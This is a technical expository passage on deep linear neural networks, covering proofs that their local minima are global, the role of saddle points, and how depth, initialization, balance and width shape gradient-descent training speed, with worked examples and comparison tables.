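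Singh and colleagues proved a much weaker result for nonlinear networks. For one hidden layer with ReLU or a similar activation, and under a mild condition on the data, the rank of the Gauss-Newton part is at most $d_1(d_0+d_L-1)$ when every hidden unit is active on some inputs. The network has $d_1(d_0+d_L)$ weights, so the theorem guarantees one flat direction per hidden unit at a perfect fit. This matches the number of symmetries that remain in the nonlinear network. Multiplying the weights entering a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing those leaving it by the same number still leaves the network's function unchanged, but mixing the units with an arbitrary invertible matrix no longer does. With 64 inputs, 30 hidden units and 10 outputs, the theorem allows up to 2,190 curved directions out of 2,220 at a perfect fit, while a linear network of the same shape has 640.

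## From 1989: why every local minimum is a global one

Gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, so on a non-convex surface it might settle in a local minimum with a high loss. By the late 1980s, simulations had persuaded several researchers that this seldom happened to neural networks, but nobody had a proof. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, gave the lack of a proof as a reason to study the linear case carefully. Kawaguchi notes that finding the global minimum of a general non-convex function is NP-complete, which means that no efficient method is known, and that a 1992 paper proved a similar result for training a three-unit network. In his account, such worries were a major reason the field shrank, as many researchers turned to models that need only convex optimisation.

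### Two layers: keeping some modes and dropping the rest

Baldi and Hornik took a network with two weight matrices, equally many inputs and outputs, and a hidden layer no wider than either. Their argument is short for whitened inputs. Fix $W_2$ and suppose that its columns are linearly independent. The loss is then convex in $W_1$, and least squares gives the best choice, $W_1=(W_2^TW_2)^{-1}W_2^TM$. The end-to-end matrix becomes

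$$W = PM, \qquad P = W_2(W_2^TW_2)^{-1}W_2^T ,$$

where $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W_2$.

At a critical point the gradient for $W_2$ vanishes as well, so $(W-M)W_1^T=0$. Multiplying on the right by $W_2^T$ turns this into $PMM^TP = MM^TP$. The left side is symmetric, so the right side must be too, and $P$ commutes with $MM^T$. If the modes of $M$ have distinct, nonzero strengths, this is possible only when $P$ projects onto the span of some of the singular vectors $u_\alpha$. Writing $I$ for the set of modes it keeps, the end-to-end matrix and the loss are

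$$W = \sum_{\alpha\in I} s_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^T, \qquad \ell = \tfrac12\sum_{\alpha\notin I}s_\alpha^2 .$$

So at every critical point, the network has learned some modes exactly and the others not at all. For unwhitened inputs, the loss formula uses the singular values of $M\Sigma_x^{1/2}$ instead of those of $M$, and adds the error that no linear function can remove.

The global minimum keeps as many of the strongest modes as there are hidden units. In an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, these modes are the leading principal components of the data, which explains the paper's title. With ten modes and three hidden units, there are 120 ways to keep three modes, and only one of them gives the global minimum.

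Baldi and Hornik showed that every wrong choice is a saddle point. Suppose that the network keeps mode $i$ and drops a stronger mode $k$. Replace $u_i$ in the column space of $W_2$ by the slightly tilted vector $(u_i+\varepsilon u_k)/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$ and refit $W_1$. The loss falls by

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{s_k^2-s_i^2}{2},$$

however small $\varepsilon$ is.

Critical points that keep fewer modes than there are hidden units need a separate argument. At these points, $W_2$ has lower rank than the hidden layer allows, so some of the incoming weights in $W_1$ can change without affecting the product $W_2 W_1$. A small change of this kind gives $W_1$ full rank. The loss is then strictly convex in $W_2$, and a small change in $W_2$ lowers it.

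### One hidden unit and the target diag(3, 1)

The smallest example with a wrong choice has two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, with target $M=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$. The weights are a column $a=(a_1,a_2)^T$ and a row $b^T=(b_1,b_2)$, and the loss is

$$\tfrac12\left[(3-a_1b_1)^2+(1-a_2b_2)^2+(a_1b_2)^2+(a_2b_1)^2\right].$$

One hidden unit can keep at most one mode. The table gives the three possible outcomes and the Hessian's eigenvalues for each when the weights are balanced, meaning that $a$ and $b$ have the same length.

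| Balanced weights | End-to-end matrix | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=b=(0,0)$ | 0 | 5 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | saddle |
| $a=b=(0,1)$ | diag(0, 1) | 4.5 | −2, 0, 2, 4 | saddle |
| $a=b=(\sqrt3,0)$ | diag(3, 0) | 0.5 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | global minimum |

At the second point the network has learned the weaker mode. We can lower the loss by rotating $a$ towards the stronger one, setting $a=(\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$, and refitting $b$, which gives $b=(3\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$. The loss along this path is $4.5-4\sin^2\theta$, which decreases all the way from $\theta=0$ to $\theta=\pi/2$, where it reaches 0.5. The most negative curvature at the second point, −2, is in the direction that increases $a_1$ and $b_1$ equally.

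### From two layers to any depth

Baldi and Hornik asserted without proof that the main features of this landscape carry over to networks with several hidden layers. According to an informal argument from the same period, multiplying together the matrices on each side of the narrowest hidden layer gives a two-layer network that can compute exactly the same functions, so its local minima should match those of the deep network.

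Kawaguchi showed with a small example that two parametrizations with equal expressive power can have different local minima. The example multiplies three matrices whose entries are all either 1 or a single number $w$, arranged so that their product is $2w^2+w^3$. This product takes every real value, just as a free number $a$ does, but it has a local minimum at $w=0$ while $a$ has none. Because the entries are tied together, unlike those of a deep linear network, the example refutes the argument from expressive power but does not show that deep linear networks have local minima that aren't global.

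In 2016 he proved that, for squared loss at any depth and with hidden layers of any width, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. The proof works mainly with the blocks of the Hessian. When the product of the middle layers has the largest rank the hidden widths allow, any critical point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalues is a global minimum. When the rank is lower, second derivatives may not distinguish a saddle from a local minimum, because from depth 3 onwards the Hessian at some saddles has no negative eigenvalues. He handled the lower-rank points by changing the layers one at a time by tiny amounts that raise the rank without changing the loss.

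The theorem also assumes that the inputs and the input–output covariance have full rank, that the output is no wider than the input, and that the modes have distinct strengths. Kawaguchi calls the conditions on the data realistic and easy to satisfy. Zhu, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks*, object that the covariance condition restricts the target as well as the inputs. If a linear rule generated the outputs without noise, its rank must equal the number of outputs, which excludes low-rank targets.

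### A proof for wide hidden layers

In *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, Thomas Laurent and James von Brecht removed every assumption about the data and extended the result from squared loss to any convex differentiable loss. They require each hidden layer to be at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower. A classification network meets this condition whenever every hidden layer has at least as many units as there are classes. Their proof uses only linear algebra, and its main steps fit into a few paragraphs.

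Let $f(W)$ be the loss as a function of the end-to-end matrix $W$, and let $G$ be its gradient. For squared loss with whitened inputs, $G$ is the error $E$. As before, $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the products of the layers after and before layer $k$, so the gradient for layer $k$ is $A_k^TGB_k^T$. At a local minimum, all these layer gradients are zero. Since $f$ is convex, $W$ minimises it over all matrices if $G = 0$, so it is enough to show that $G = 0$. We can assume that the input is no wider than the output, since otherwise we can transpose everything. Every hidden layer then has at least $d_0$ units.

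The easy case is when $B_L$, the product of all layers but the last, sends no nonzero input to zero. The last layer's condition, transposed, is $B_LG^T=0$, so $B_L$ sends every column of $G^T$ to zero. Those columns must therefore be zero, which gives $G=0$.

Otherwise, let $k$ be the first layer for which $W_k\cdots W_1$ sends some nonzero input to zero. For every hidden layer $j$ from $k$ onwards, the product $W_j\cdots W_1$ has rank below $d_0$. Layer $j$ has at least $d_0$ units, so some unit vector $z_j$ is perpendicular to every signal that reaches it. We can therefore add $\delta yz_j^T$ to $W_{j+1}$, for any vector $y$ and any small $\delta$, without changing the function the network computes, and we can do this for several such layers at once.

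The changed weights have the same loss as the original local minimum and lie close to it, so they are local minima themselves, and their gradients vanish too. Mark the changed matrices with a tilde. The transposed condition for layer $k$ is now $B_kG^T\tilde W_L\cdots\tilde W_{k+1}=0$. By the choice of $k$, the matrix $B_k$ sends no nonzero vector to zero, so

$$G^T\,\tilde W_L\cdots\tilde W_{k+1}=0 .$$

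This equation holds with and without the change to $W_{k+1}$. Subtracting one version from the other gives $G^T\tilde W_L\cdots\tilde W_{k+2}\,yz_k^T=0$ for every $y$, and hence $G^T\tilde W_L\cdots\tilde W_{k+2}=0$, which has one fewer matrix in the product. Repeating the step removes the other matrices and gives $G^T=0$.

For example, in a scalar network of depth 2 with a nonzero target, the weights $(0,0)$ and $(0,\delta)$ with $\delta \neq 0$ have the same product and therefore the same loss. The gradient is zero at $(0,0)$ but not at $(0,\delta)$, so some points near $(0,\delta)$ have lower loss than the origin. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, the origin cannot be a local minimum.

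The loss must be both convex and differentiable. Laurent and von Brecht give a convex but non-differentiable function, $f(x,y)=|x|+\max(1-y,0)-1$, and a network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs. The weights $W_1=0$ and $W_2=(1,0)^T$ give $f=0$, although the minimum is $-1$. Small changes to these weights produce only outputs with $|y|\le|x|/2$, where $f$ is at least $|x|/2$, so the point is a local minimum but not a global one. With the smooth but non-convex function $x^2-y^2$, the same weights are again a local minimum, even though the function has a saddle at the origin. Without convexity, the proof guarantees only that $G=0$ for differentiable functions.

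### Narrow layers and the set of low-rank matrices

If some hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the network can represent only matrices of rank at most $q$, the smallest width. The set of these matrices is not convex. For example, when $q = 1$, it contains diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) but not their midpoint, which has rank 2. Restricting a convex loss to this set can create critical points even without the factorisation.

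Matthew Trager, Kathlén Kohn and Joan Bruna separate the two sources in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*. At a matrix of rank exactly $q$, small changes in the weights can move the matrix in every direction along the set, whichever factorisation the network uses. A critical point there is pure, meaning it comes from the shape of the set. At lower rank, a critical point with $G\ne0$ comes from the parametrisation. It is always a saddle because, as in the proof above, weights with the same product and a nonzero gradient lie arbitrarily close to it. For a convex loss, any bad local minimum therefore has full rank $q$, and the network has one exactly when the loss restricted to the low-rank set has one.

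In the diag(3, 1) example, the width determines which source a critical point comes from. With one hidden unit, diag(0, 1) is a pure critical point, because it is a critical point of the distance to $M$ among rank-1 matrices. With two hidden units, the network can compute every 2×2 matrix, so the only pure critical point is $M$ itself. Weights that compute diag(0, 1) can still have zero gradient, but only because of how they factorise it. The possible critical losses are now 5, 4.5, 0.5 and 0, and diag(3, 0), the best solution with one hidden unit, is a saddle. Wendin and Altafini report that the same formula for the critical losses holds at any depth when the data have full rank and the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output.

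If the network has a single output, then for any smooth convex loss, every critical point with a nonzero end-to-end matrix is a global minimum.

*Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (Zhang, 2019) turns the old idea of cutting the network at its narrowest layer into a proof. Each half alone satisfies Laurent and von Brecht's width condition, so each half is optimal when the other stays fixed. A perturbation argument like theirs then shows that both halves have full rank at a bad local minimum, which is the step the informal argument lacked. At full rank, a small change in the last matrix can produce any small change in the upper half, and the first matrix does the same for the lower half, so a bad local minimum of the deep network is also one of the two-layer network. For any given data and convex differentiable loss, the deep network has bad local minima exactly when the two-layer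 network does.

Zhang combined this reduction with a two-layer theorem that needs no assumptions and obtained the first unconditional result for squared loss. The table shows how the conditions for having no bad local minima have weakened.

| Work | Depth | Loss | Widths | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldi and Hornik (1989) | 2 | squared | input and output equal, hidden layer no wider | full rank, distinct nonzero strengths |
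| Kawaguchi (2016) | any | squared | output no wider than input | full-rank inputs and covariance, distinct strengths |
| *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) | any | squared | any | full-rank inputs and outputs |
| *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) | any | any convex differentiable | no hidden layer narrower than both ends | any |
| Zhang (2019) | any | squared | any | any |

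### Why the squared loss is special

No theorem in the table covers narrow layers together with a general convex loss, because bad local minima can exist in that case. The example with one hidden unit shows this if the squared errors on the two off-diagonal entries are multiplied by a number $c$, which keeps the loss a convex quadratic function of the end-to-end matrix. At $a=b=(0,1)$, the curvatures in the directions that change $a_1$ and $b_1$ are then $c-3$ and $c+3$. With $c=1$ the first is −2, which is the descent direction found earlier. With $c=4$ they are 1 and 7, so the descent direction disappears. The other two curvatures are 2 and 0, and the zero comes from the rescaling symmetry. This point is therefore a bad local minimum, with loss 4.5, while $a=b=(\sqrt3,0)$ gives 0.5.

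For the ordinary squared loss, Trager and colleagues prove a sharper version of Baldi and Hornik's description. If the $r$ modes of the target have distinct, nonzero strengths, the distance to the target has exactly $\binom{r}{q}$ critical points among matrices of rank $q$, one for each choice of $q$ modes. The number of negative curvatures at each critical point equals the number of pairs in which the network keeps a weaker mode and drops a stronger one, so it is zero only when the network keeps the $q$ strongest modes. The result also holds for unwhitened inputs, because multiplying by an invertible $\Sigma_x^{1/2}$ maps the set of low-rank matrices onto itself.

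A general linear change to the errors does not preserve this set. Trager and colleagues compare this to measuring the distance from a point to a curve. On a circle, the distance has one nearest and one farthest point for almost every starting point, but on an ellipse it can have two or four critical points, depending on where the starting point lies. They tested 3×3 matrices of rank 1 by applying a random linear map to the nine errors before squaring them. Of 2,000 random cases, 597 had a single local minimum, and the other 1,403 had between two and four. These results show that convexity does not rule out bad minima. They do not show how often a narrow network trained with cross-entropy has them, because the problems were tiny and the losses artificial.

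The global minima can form several connected components. When the best end-to-end matrix has rank $q$, Trager and colleagues count $2^b$ components, where $b$ is the number of hidden layers of width exactly $q$. A scalar network with $L$ weights and a nonzero target has $2^{L-1}$ components, one for each choice of weight signs whose product matches the sign of the target.

### Saddles, time and activation functions

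The theorems apply to networks without activation functions or a penalty on the size of the weights. Such a penalty can create additional minima. Kawaguchi also stated a version for ReLU networks, but it assumes that each path through the network is switched on at random, independently of the inputs and weights. Averaging over the switches leaves a linear network, so the result does not depend on the nonlinearity. He acknowledged that the theory did not yet apply directly to practice, and concluded that any bad minima in a nonlinear network must come from its activations. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, found that even slight nonlinearities can produce such minima.

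In linear networks, the remaining obstacle is saddles. Baldi and Hornik warned that gradient descent could get stuck in one, but thought it unlikely when the weights change after every one or few examples. In *Linear Learning* (1989), Baldi added that saddles with a lower loss are harder to leave because they have fewer directions of escape. Counting pairs of modes shows that this is only a tendency. With mode strengths of 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and two hidden units, keeping the first and last modes gives a loss of 14.5 and three directions of negative curvature, whereas keeping the second and third gives a loss of 52.5 and only two such directions.

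For two-layer networks, Zhu and colleagues proved that every saddle is strict if the inputs have full rank. They cite general results showing that gradient descent from random starting weights almost surely avoids strict saddles. In deeper networks some saddles are non-strict, so those results don't cover every case. Wendin and Altafini note that gradient flow always converges to some critical point but may slow down considerably near a non-strict saddle.

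Even a strict saddle can delay training for a long time. Near the point $a=b=(0,1)$ in the diag(3, 1) example, gradient flow amplifies a small deviation in the downhill direction like $e^{2t}$, so a deviation of one millionth reaches order 1 after about 7 units of time. If the target is diag(1.01, 1) instead, the curvature at the same weights is −0.01, and the escape takes about 1,400 units.

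## From 2013: how depth, starting weights and preconditioning set the speed of learning

A loss without bad local minima can still take a very long time to minimise. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues gave the first exact account of training time by solving the gradient flow equations of deep linear networks for a special class of starting weights. Their solution gives the full learning curve of every mode and shows how strongly the speed of learning depends on depth and the size of the initial weights.

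### The learning curve of a single mode

The scalar network, with product $p=w_1\cdots w_L$ and target $m$, already contains the main result. Under gradient flow each weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = (m-p)\,p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the product of the other weights. The product therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \sum_i p_i\frac{dw_i}{dt} = (m-p)\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

If all the weights start at the same positive value $w$, they have equal gradients and stay equal. Then $p=w^L$ and $p_i=w^{L-1}=p^{1-1/L}$, so

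$$\frac{dp}{dt} = L\,p^{\,2-2/L}\,(m-p).$$

The factor $m-p$ slows learning near the end. The factor $p^{2-2/L}$ slows it at the beginning, except at depth 1, where it equals 1. From depth 2 onwards, a small product grows slowly at first, which gives a plateau, and then rises quickly to the target. At depth 2 the solution is the S-shaped curve

$$p(t) = \frac{m\,e^{2mt}}{e^{2mt}-1+m/p(0)} .$$

A network of matrices splits into scalar networks if the singular vectors of its layers line up. Let $U$ and $V$ hold the output and input singular vectors of the target $M$, and suppose that

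$$W_k = R_kD_kR_{k-1}^T, \qquad R_0=V,\quad R_L=U,$$

with orthogonal matrices $R_k$ and diagonal matrices $D_k$. Each layer then passes a mode to the next layer without mixing it with the others. The gradient for layer $k$ has the same form, a diagonal matrix between $R_k$ and $R_{k-1}^T$, so training changes only the diagonal entries. Mode $\alpha$ follows the scalar equation with $m=s_\alpha$, and at depth 2 it takes a time proportional to $1/s_\alpha$, apart from a logarithm. Small random weights do not satisfy the alignment condition, but Saxe and colleagues found that simulated linear networks started from such weights followed the formula closely.

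### How long the plateau lasts

Early in training $p$ is much smaller than $m$, and the equation for one weight reduces to $dw/dt = m\,w^{L-1}$. With $m=1$, the time a weight needs to grow from $\varepsilon$ to 1, ignoring saturation, is

$$\ln(1/\varepsilon)\quad (L=2), \qquad\qquad \frac{\varepsilon^{-(L-2)}-1}{L-2}\quad (L\ge3).$$

The first column of times below uses this approximation with $\varepsilon=0.01$. The other two come from the full equation.

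| Depth | Weight grows from 0.01 to 1, no saturation | Product reaches 0.1 | Product goes from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 99 | 98 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 4,999 | 1.8 |

Nearly all the extra time at depths 3 and 4 passes before the network shows any visible learning. The rise itself takes about two units of time at every depth. Starting the weights at 0.001 instead of 0.01 adds 2.3 units to the wait before the rise at depth 2, but multiplies that wait by ten at depth 3 and by a hundred at depth 4.

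The curvature at the origin explains the jump between depths 2 and 3. At depth 2, the Hessian there has a negative eigenvalue, which makes small weights grow exponentially. From depth 3 onwards, the Hessian at the origin is zero and growth is much slower. Watanabe and colleagues proved the same scaling for wide networks with one output and random starting weights of scale $\varepsilon$. The escape time is of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ at depth 2 and $\varepsilon^{-(L-2)}$ at depth $L \geq 3$.

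Comparing depths at equal weight size makes depth look worse than it has to be, because the starting product $\varepsilon^L$ also shrinks with depth. If every network starts from the product $10^{-4}$ instead, the times in the first column become 4.6, 20.5 and 49.5. Saxe and colleagues followed this comparison to infinite depth. For large $L$ the learning curve approaches

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = L\,p^2(m-p),$$

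so the time needed falls to zero in proportion to $1/L$. Gradient descent cannot exploit this fully, because the largest curvature grows like $Lm^2$ and the step size has to shrink to match. The two effects cancel, which leaves a finite number of steps at infinite depth. With $m=1$ and steps of size $1/L$, going from a product of 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 4 steps at depth 2 and 13 at infinite depth. Starting from 0.001, the numbers are about 9 and 1,000. The delay caused by depth is thus bounded, but it is inversely proportional to the starting strength of the mode.

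Saxe and colleagues tested the prediction by training linear networks with 2 to 99 weight matrices on MNIST, with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. They aligned the starting weights and tuned the step size separately for each depth. The number of training steps levelled off as depth increased, and the best step size fell roughly as $1/L$.

### What gradient flow conserves

The scalar equations have a simple invariant. Since $w_ip_i=p$, every squared weight changes at the same rate,

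$$\frac{d(w_i^2)}{dt} = 2p\,(m-p),$$

and so $w_i^2-w_j^2$ never changes. The matrix version follows from the layer gradients $A_k^TEB_k^T$. Because $A_k=A_{k+1}W_{k+1}$ and $B_{k+1}=W_kB_k$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dW_k}{dt}W_k^T = -A_k^TEB_k^TW_k^T = -W_{k+1}^TA_{k+1}^TEB_{k+1}^T = W_{k+1}^T\frac{dW_{k+1}}{dt}.$$

Adding each side to its own transpose yields

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_kW_k^T\right)=\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_{k+1}^TW_{k+1}\right),$$

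so the difference $W_kW_k^T-W_{k+1}^TW_{k+1}$ is constant for every pair of neighbouring layers. The proof uses nothing about $E$ except that it is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, and it therefore covers any differentiable loss.

Weights are balanced when all these differences are zero. Neighbouring layers then share their nonzero singular values, and the singular vectors on the two sides of each hidden layer line up. Substituting $W_1W_1^T=W_2^TW_2$ into $WW^T$, and then repeating the step for the later layers, gives

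$$WW^T = (W_LW_L^T)^L .$$

Every layer of a balanced network therefore has a singular value $\sigma^{1/L}$ for each nonzero singular value $\sigma$ of the end-to-end matrix. Setting every layer to the identity gives exactly balanced weights. Tiny random weights are nearly balanced because the products $W_kW_k^T$ and $W_{k+1}^TW_{k+1}$ are all tiny.

Imbalance can make learning faster. In the scalar network of depth 2, write $c=w_1^2-w_2^2$. Since $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2=c^2+4p^2$, the product obeys

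$$\frac{dp}{dt}=(m-p)\sqrt{c^2+4p^2}.$$

Starting from the weights $(1,0)$, the square root is never below 1, so there is no plateau even though the initial product is zero. Starting from $(0.01,\,0.01)$, the square root is initially 0.0002.

### Depth as a preconditioner

A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the update, speeding up some directions relative to others. Depth preconditions the gradient for the end-to-end matrix $W$ in this way. Training $W$ directly gives $dW/dt=-E$, but in a deep network the layer-sum matrix first multiplies $\mathrm{vec}(E)$. With balanced weights, this matrix depends only on $W$, since $A_kA_k^T=(WW^T)^{(L-k)/L}$ and $B_k^TB_k=(W^TW)^{(k-1)/L}$.

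For a network with a single output, $W$ is one row of numbers. Let $\rho$ be its length and $P$ the projection onto its direction. As Watanabe and colleagues show, the layer-sum matrix becomes

$$\rho^{\,2-2/L}\left(I+(L-1)P\right).$$

The network thus learns faster as $W$ grows, and $W$ moves $L$ times faster along its current direction than across it. At depth 3, the speed factors are 48 along and 16 across for a row of length 8, but only 3/16 and 1/16 for a row of length 1/8.

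Sanjeev Arora, Nadav Cohen and Elad Hazan identified this mechanism in 2018 and argued that redundant linear layers can accelerate training. According to Watanabe and colleagues, their explicit result concerns regression with the $p$-th power of the error, for $p>2$. In their two-coordinate example, one dominant coordinate limits the step size of the shallow model, so the other coordinate learns slowly. In the deep model, progress on the dominant coordinate lengthens $W$, which raises the effective step size for the slow one. The dominant coordinate stays stable because its gradient is a higher power of its shrinking error and so shrinks quickly. The gradient of the squared loss lacks the extra powers of the error, so the argument does not apply to it.

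With several outputs, the same preconditioner can make the problem worse conditioned. Suppose that all layers are square and balanced, and that the singular values of $W$ range from $\sigma_{\min}$ to $\sigma_{\max}$. The eigenvalues of the layer-sum matrix, which are also the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton part, then range from $L\sigma_{\min}^{2-2/L}$ to $L\sigma_{\max}^{2-2/L}$. Their ratio, the condition number, is

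$$\left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}\right)^{2-2/L}.$$

For singular values of 1 and 0.01, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is 1 at depth 1, 100 at depth 2 and 1,000 at depth 4, and it approaches 10,000 at great depth. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size and the smallest determines the slowest rate of progress, so the number of steps needed near the solution grows in proportion to this ratio. If all singular values of $W$ are equal, the ratio is 1 at every depth.

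The spread of singular values also separates good random starts from bad ones. Saxe and colleagues computed the singular values of products of random 1000×1000 Gaussian matrices, scaled so that each matrix preserves the length of a typical vector. As more matrices are multiplied, most singular values become vanishingly small while a few become very large. A product of random orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so all its singular values stay at 1. In their MNIST experiments, deeper networks took longer to train when they started from scaled Gaussian matrices, but not when they started from orthogonal ones. They noted that the difference in training time was modest at depths of around six.

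First training each layer to reproduce its input worked as well as starting with orthogonal weights. The theory predicts this only when the input singular vectors of the target match the principal components of the inputs, which was approximately true for MNIST.

### Starting points that fail and starting points that work

The exact curves for aligned weights don't describe gradient descent from an ordinary start. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied this case for width 1. If the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian or uniform distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then with overwhelming probability gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in $L$. Every gradient contains a product of many weights, which is typically tiny. The average size of a standard Gaussian number is below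 0.8, so the average size of a product of 50 of them is below 0.00002. The hard part of the proof is showing that the gradients remain tiny throughout a neighbourhood of the start. Shamir also proved a nearly matching upper bound for the squared loss, so the time is not much worse than exponential.

Starting all the weights near 1 avoids tiny gradients at first, but it does not help if the target is $-1$. All the weights then shrink together, the product becomes exponentially small, and progress stalls until one weight crosses zero. If the weights are exactly equal, none ever crosses, because gradient flow carries them all to the saddle at the origin. Shamir tested whether the same happens with matrices by training 25×25 layers towards the target $-I$ at depths 2 to 8, with 50 runs for each type of initialization and a limit of a billion steps. The results suggested that training time can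 grow exponentially with depth in these networks too.

*Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations* (2018), by Peter Bartlett, Dave Helmbold and Phil Long, shows that training from identity layers works for symmetric targets whose eigenvalues are all positive. The number of steps is at most polynomial in the depth, the condition number of the target and the logarithm of the required accuracy.

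Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, replaced the identity with two more general conditions for whitened data. The starting weights must be approximately balanced, and the end-to-end matrix must satisfy

$$\lVert W(0)-M\rVert_F \le \sigma_{\min}(M)-c$$

for some $c>0$. The second condition puts the start closer to the target than any rank-deficient matrix is. In the scalar network with target 1, it requires a starting product between $c$ and $2-c$, which rules out a wrong sign.

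The proof is short for gradient flow and exactly balanced weights. The loss never rises, so $W$ never moves further from $M$, and its smallest singular value stays at least $c$. Every eigenvalue of the layer-sum matrix is then at least $c^{2-2/L}$, which gives

$$\ell(t)\le \ell(0)\,e^{-2c^{2-2/L}t}.$$

Most of the paper extends this to finite steps and approximate balance. It also gives examples where training fails when one of the two conditions does not hold.

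With one output, small random weights satisfy the distance condition with probability close to ½. Du and Hu (2019) point out in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that the probability becomes exponentially small when there are many inputs and outputs.

Arora and colleagues therefore proposed a balanced start, which draws the end-to-end matrix at random and splits its singular values evenly among the layers. They compared this with independent random layers on a regression task with 128 sensor readings as inputs. At depth 3, independent layers converged within a few hundred steps over a range of initial weight sizes. At depth 8 this range was much narrower, and outside it training often failed to converge in a million steps. With balanced starts, both networks converged quickly for almost every initial weight size. Balanced starts also made training faster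 and more stable in a small ReLU network on MNIST, which the theory does not cover.

### What width buys

Du and Hu removed all restrictions on the data and the target by making the network wide. Let $r$ be the rank of the inputs and $\kappa$ the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of their covariance. If the starting weights are Gaussian and each hidden layer has at least about $L\,r\,d_L\,\kappa^3$ units, ignoring logarithms and the size of the target, gradient descent reaches accuracy $\epsilon$ in about $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, the same rate as in ordinary linear regression.

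The proof tracks the layer-sum matrix, with the data included, through training. In a wide network, its eigenvalues stay within constant factors of $L$ times those for regression. The end-to-end matrix therefore moves $L$ times faster at a given step size, but the largest stable step size is $L$ times smaller, so depth has no net effect on the number of steps.

Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, showed that the required width grows with the depth $L$ for Gaussian initial weights but not for random orthogonal ones, with the same convergence rate. They also proved that if the widths of a Gaussian-initialized network are at most of order $L^{1-\gamma}$ for some positive $\gamma$, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays within 20 per cent of its value for zero output for a number of steps exponential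 in $L^\gamma$. Networks with Gaussian initial weights therefore go from practically untrainable to trainable when the width is roughly proportional to the depth.

Residual networks can also avoid this problem, because each layer adds a correction to its input and is the identity when that correction is zero. Zou, Long and Gu (2020), in *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets*, kept the first and last transformations fixed and started all the corrections at zero. With suitable random transformations at the two ends, their width condition for global convergence is weaker than Du and Hu's by a factor of order $\kappa L$. With a modified identity at each end, a width of $d_0+d_L$ is enough.

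*Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks* (2019) trains every layer and initializes only the output layer to zero. In the scalar network, the weights then start at $(1,\dots,1,0)$, and the conservation law gives $w_i^2=1+w_L^2$ for every $i<L$. Those weights therefore never fall below 1, so $p_L\ge1$ and the error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t}$. The last weight can become positive or negative, so the network can reach a target of either sign.

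The guarantees and the two negative results compare as follows.

| Starting weights | Hidden width | Data and target | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random (Shamir) | 1 | one number, such as −1 | exponential in depth |
| Gaussian (Hu and colleagues) | at most about $L^{1-\gamma}$ | noiseless linear data | exponential in $L^\gamma$ |
| Gaussian (Du and Hu) | at least about $L\,r\,d_L\,\kappa^3$ | any | $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ |
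| Orthogonal (Hu and colleagues) | independent of depth | any | $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ |
| Nearly balanced (Arora and colleagues) | no layer narrower than both ends | whitened, start close to target | $\log(1/\epsilon)$, with a factor set by $c$, depth and target |
| Identity (*Gradient descent with identity initialization*) | all widths equal | whitened, positive definite target | polynomial in depth |

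In Hu and colleagues' proof for wide networks, each layer moves only a short distance from its starting point, and that distance shrinks as $1/L$. The network's output is then almost linear in its weights, a regime known as lazy learning. This removes the plateaus, but also most of what distinguishes a deep linear network from plain regression.

### Random starts when the weights move substantially

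Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, analysed training from random starting weights without confining the weights to a small region. They let the width, input dimension and number of examples grow together in fixed proportions. In that limit, a closed set of equations predicts the training and test losses at every step. The equations track how strongly each layer's signals correlate between different training times, and how those signals respond to small disturbances.

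Their theory reproduces how the scaling of a network's output affects the best step size, which matters for tuning large networks. If the output carries a factor of one over the square root of the width, training becomes lazy as the network gets wider, and the best step size drifts upwards. If the factor is one over the width, with the step size rescaled to match, the features keep changing at any width. The best step size stays nearly constant, and wider networks learn faster. For residual networks, multiplying each layer's correction by $1/\sqrt{L}$ has the same benefit across depths. Without that factor, the best step size shifts by several orders of magnitude as depth increases.

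Bordelon and Pehlevan also asked how quickly the loss falls when the data have many directions of unequal variance. Let the $i$-th input direction have variance $i^{-a}$ and the target have coefficient $i^{-b}$ along it. The difficulty of the task depends on

$$\gamma = \frac{a+2b-1}{a},$$

and a single-layer model's loss falls as $t^{-\gamma}$. For hard tasks, those with $\gamma<1$, Bordelon and Pehlevan derived the faster decay $t^{-2\gamma/(1+\gamma)}$ for every depth from 2 upwards.

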